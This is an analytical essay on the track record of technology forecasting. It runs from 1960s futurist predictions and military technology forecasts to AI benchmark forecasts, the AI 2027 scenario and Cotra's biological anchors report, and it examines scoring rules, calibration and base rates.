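Even at 65% each, the score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident on either reading, unless one accepts their statement elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict the future. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is no way to tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

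About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright credits the steady improvement in computing that people could already see in 1967. He gave this explanation after he knew which field had done well, and it does not show that trendlines would have beaten Kahn and Wiener across the whole list. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) concludes that a person extending the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, as Kahn and Wiener's institute did, and too little only in electronics. He offers no figures, but his account suggests that a simple trend would have made many of the same mistakes.

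Some of the misses also had little to do with technology. Kay writes that automated department stores were feasible by 1998 but that people did not want them.

An older set of forecasts had a similar hit rate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, which counts against the idea that forecasters are usually too cautious. Forecasters were least accurate about the effects of a technology.

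### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close to the predicted year. The event could be early or late by up to 30% of the time between the forecast and its target date, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

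These rates appear in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, whose own result was very different. They took 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to judge them. The average accuracy was 76%.

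Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and one was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their rule allows a 24-year forecast to be off by at most 7.2 years, which means the vehicle would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027. The lower figure matters to a buyer who has to choose a year, while a research manager deciding which technologies to fund may care more about the higher one.

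The Army study's scoring was generous in other ways too. It gave partial credit, and it counted a technology as achieved if it had passed its tests or gone on sale anywhere in the world. On an even looser measure, whether the forecast pointed to a promising area of research, 89% of the statements succeeded. Kott and Perconti also turned statements such as "this may be possible if research goes well" into plain predictions. That could raise or lower the forecasters' scores, and it removed any sign of how sure they had been.

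A perfect score was impossible because the sources contradicted one another. For example, one predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have such guns.

The Army study left out technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone having forecast them. This is its most serious gap, because a list of forecasts can have a hit rate of 76% and still leave out the breakthroughs that mattered most. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the omission and note that a country could face a catastrophic surprise from an unforecast technology.

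The study does support Albright's finding about computing. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology were 87% accurate, compared with 65% for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate. Three sets of forecasts show the same pattern, though neither later study could explain it.

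### Whether it happens and when

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting which events would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is plausible, since people in a field know which projects are under way, while a trendline estimates how fast a technology is improving. Similarly, when Octave Chanute forecast flight, he identified the main obstacle but gave no year.

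The comparison, however, does not control for the difficulty of the questions. Analysts can extrapolate a trend only when someone has measured the quantity for years, and such quantities may be easier to forecast by any method. A controlled study would have to compare expert forecasts with those from a trend rule on the same questions.

Events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. If forecasters generally predicted events too early, most would have come later than predicted. In another project that Kott and Perconti describe, experts estimated when new technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. The typical error on ten-year forecasts ranged from one year in one direction to three years in the other.

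The two scientists also cite a set of 18 scenarios about mental health care, written in 1981. The forecasters expected half of them to happen by 2011 and half not to, and they were right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The forecasters probably knew something, but 18 predictions are too few to tell how much.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Published hit rates leave out the forecasts that were too vague to check. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 report for the US Defense Department by Carie Mullins, who also worked on the paper by Fye and colleagues. Analysts found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents and judged 2,092 specific enough to assess. They checked 1,055 against later evidence, so the results cover fewer than half of the forecasts they found.

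In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) examines such studies for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concludes that it is hard to learn much from the studies. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how often a reliable forecast had to be right. Another was for a central store of information with "wide access". The internet fulfilled that forecast in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

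Even a precise forecast that proves accurate may not show skill if the question was easy. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is simple to check, but someone who extended the existing growth rate might have come just as close. Muehlhauser found that studies seldom include such a baseline. Mullins's report compared forecasts with random guesses, and six of eight methods did better than guessing. But Muehlhauser does not find the report's model of a random guess convincing, and it is hard to say what a random guess about a weather forecast in 1964 would be.

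He regards the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments as the best available alternative, because their questions had a fixed set of possible answers. If a country's borders can expand, contract or stay the same, someone guessing at random has a one-in-three chance of being right. But most questions in Tetlock's later project resolved within six months, and the long-term results Tetlock published in 2005 mostly covered three to five years. They concerned politics and economics more than inventions.

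The choice of grader makes a large difference when the wording is loose. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, judged that 49% of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list had clearly arrived and another 25% had come close, so a lenient grader could have reported 74%. He scores his own and his colleagues' past forecasts at 67%, and he says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78% of the time and wrong only 3% of the time. Luu, a stricter outside grader, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% in *Futurist predictions* and declined to score another well-known futurist because his predictions were too vague. These figures cover different people and different forecasts, so they do not show how much of the range is due to leniency, but they illustrate why a percentage is almost useless without its scoring rule.

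### Experts and trends on the cost of energy

Experts and trend models can be compared more fairly on energy costs, because both have forecast the same quantities. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) examines six energy technologies whose costs experts had forecast in earlier surveys. It uses Moore's law and Wright's law, the two formulas that had done best in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, to produce forecasts from the data available at the time. It then compares both sets of forecasts with the actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

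The trend models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a research centre that took part. The models' 90% ranges also contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. For costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower.

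Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews often find experts' forecasts seriously overconfident. Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the first hindsight experiments, co-wrote the paper.

However, while the experts and the models both predicted that energy technology would get cheaper, costs fell further than either had predicted for five of the six technologies. Wind experts had to revise their views in a similar way. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports forecasts up to 2050 that took account of large cost reductions in the five years since an earlier survey.

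Five misses out of six are weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate technology than they may seem, because the same climate policies and growth in demand affected the costs of several of the six technologies at once. The misses could amount to only one or two independent surprises. Meng and her colleagues warn against assuming that trend models would beat experts on most other technologies. When a technology is so new that nobody has cost data, a forecaster has no trend to use and may have to rely on experts.

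### A mathematics score that arrived three years early

In August 2021 the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from Hypermind, a site where people earn money for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. These were the central forecasts for the first year and the results:

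| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on two of the four tests, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the tests independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The site limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain the MMLU miss but is unlikely to explain the MATH one.

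The forecasters correctly expected rapid progress on the MATH benchmark but underestimated its speed. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and they predicted 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. AI systems reached about that level three years earlier than predicted.

The forecast was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, a result Google published on the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the previous record of about 7% would have stood, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. The large error is still informative, because the model existed whether or not Google had announced it, but a yearly score can depend heavily on when a single result is published.

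In 2021, forecasters had hardly any trend on the MATH benchmark to extend, because researchers had tested only a few models on it. A person who assumed no change would have done slightly worse than the forecasters. One reader suggested afterwards that other tests could have supplied a base rate. On a test of predicting missing words, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of the test's release. But that example was chosen in hindsight. For a base rate, a forecaster would need results from many new tests, including those on which scores barely moved.

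Low scores also make forecast errors lopsided. A forecaster who predicts a score of 12.7% can be too low by about 87 points but too high by only about 13. So when researchers choose tests that current models fail, large misses will tend to be underestimates, even if the forecasters have no bias.

### The second year and the 2022 tournament

Forecasts were more accurate a year later. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2023, and explained his reasoning. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again missed badly on MMLU.

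Steinhardt had recorded his reasons, so he could also check whether he had been right by luck. He had correctly predicted that MMLU scores would rise and that the main cause would be companies building larger models. For MATH, he had listed most of the improvements that helped but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same two tests in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and AI specialists made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then forecast again. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

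The tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030, so nobody could score the forecasts in 2023. Steinhardt used the newer Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the truth. It gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI specialists' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. Results should exceed a 95th percentile only 5% of the time, so both groups looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so. But the Metaculus forecast could also have been wrong.

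The record on MATH at the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a Metaculus question. The AI specialists' 95th percentile had been 95%, so the result was just inside their range, if both questions used the same rules and closing date. The Metaculus page also shows a community forecast of 95%, but that forecast dates from when the question closed on 1 January 2025. By then most of the forecasters could look up the answer, so it doesn't show what they expected in 2021.

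The Forecasting Research Institute's later report on the tournament's accuracy includes forecasts of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their log scores are −5.4 and −3.5, so the experts scored 1.9 bits better. The experts' figure is almost the same as the 8% that Christiano and Metaculus gave for the same achievement. Superforecasters could give a low probability for 2025 and still think a later gold medal possible, so this was again an error about the date.

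Superforecasters earn the title mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within months. Assuming that little will change often works on such questions, but it may have made their AI forecasts less accurate. The specialists may also have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva before the forecasts were due. One participant in the tournament knew GPT-4's result on MMLU months before the public did, and chose not to answer that question.

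### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts from a survey about AI progress in 2025 had much smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results on five tests. The last column below shows the actual improvement divided by the predicted improvement.

| Test | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of predicted gain |
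|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. The starting scores exclude o3, an OpenAI model that raised the record on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. If o3's score is used as the starting point, the actual gain was 56% of the predicted gain, so the overestimate looks larger.

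On FrontierMath, a forecaster who assumed no change would have been wrong by 39 points, or by 17 if they already knew o3's score of 24%. The survey forecast was wrong by less than one point. That is a real success on a test where scores had been close to zero, as they were on MATH when forecasters made predictions about it in 2021. But the survey forecasters had already seen several tests, including MATH, go from near failure to high scores.

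In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results, forecasts were again too low. The median forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was 14%, but models reached 33%. The median forecast for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours in May.

The time-horizon forecast was then only about 10% above the existing record, with more than seven months to go. METR's 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, a 10% increase takes about 18 days. Someone who extended the trend from May would have expected a much longer horizon by December, but would also have had newer data than the forecasters. In both of these misses, the forecasters expected improvement but underestimated its size.

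### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose engine chart appeared in the Wright Flyer case, and several colleagues. It describes AI systems that speed up AI research and become far more capable than humans within a few years. The group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, then later gave a figure of 75%.

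Dividing an event's predicted time by the pace gives the time it would take at that pace. An event set for April 2027 in the scenario, two years after publication, would take 2 ÷ 0.65 = 3.1 years at the lower pace, arriving in about May 2028, and 2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.7 years at the higher pace, arriving in about December 2027. This assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario AI accelerates its own development, so a small shortfall early on could lead to a longer delay or disappear.

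Progress at 65% of the predicted pace is still fast, and many people who gave later dates in 2025 may have been further from the truth. But *AI 2027* overestimated progress in the same year that survey forecasters underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld, so forecasters did not all underestimate AI in 2025. The *AI 2027* group also graded its own work, and someone else might have combined the measures of progress into a different number. The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and for publishing the shortfall.

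Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" also moved to a later date. The question is when a single system will pass a set of very different tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The question has not resolved, and a sensible forecast can move later without any bad news, so the move does not show that the earlier date was wrong.

Suppose that an event has a 20% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has not happened after *n* years is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to one half when

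*n* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.8) = 3.1 years

If an event has a constant 20% chance of happening each year, the median forecast date is 3.1 years away. After a year without the event, the median is still 3.1 years away, so the forecast date is now a year later. Only a larger shift would suggest that forecasters had become more pessimistic. A forecaster who expected steady progress towards a known threshold, however, should keep roughly the same date if progress goes as planned. In that case, any delay means that something went more slowly than expected, or that one of the required tests attracted little effort.

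### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", estimated when AI would arrive that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, with a median of around 2050. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and used quantities from biology as possible answers, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much computation. The argument resembles the case for flight based on engine power, using a trend in computing and a threshold taken from nature.

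The date depends on how quickly affordable computation grows and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Suppose the amount needed starts at a million times what anyone can afford, a gap of about 20 doublings. If affordable computation doubles every two years and the amount needed halves every two years, the gap closes by one doubling a year, and the date is 20 years away. If the amount needed instead halves every eight months, the gap closes by two doublings a year, and the date is 10 years away.

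Later assessments mostly attribute the late date to this input, because algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed. Her defenders reply that in 2020 she had essentially one study of algorithmic progress to work from, and its rate was much too slow. She also rounded that rate down, but rounding it up would still have given a date that they now consider far too late. They think most of her other estimates were about right and that this one made the forecast wrong.

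A critic has suggested, less charitably, that people wanted a respectable answer and would have adjusted something else to get one. When Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the revision mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events. That shows she had more freedom in choosing her inputs than the defence implies. But she revised her median before ChatGPT's release changed public opinion about AI, which makes social pressure a weaker explanation.

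Nobody can yet score the forecast of 2050. Critics who call it too late are comparing it with more recent forecasts, as Steinhardt did with the tournament, and those could turn out to be too early. Critics can already check the rate of algorithmic progress that the forecast assumed, which was wrong in magnitude.
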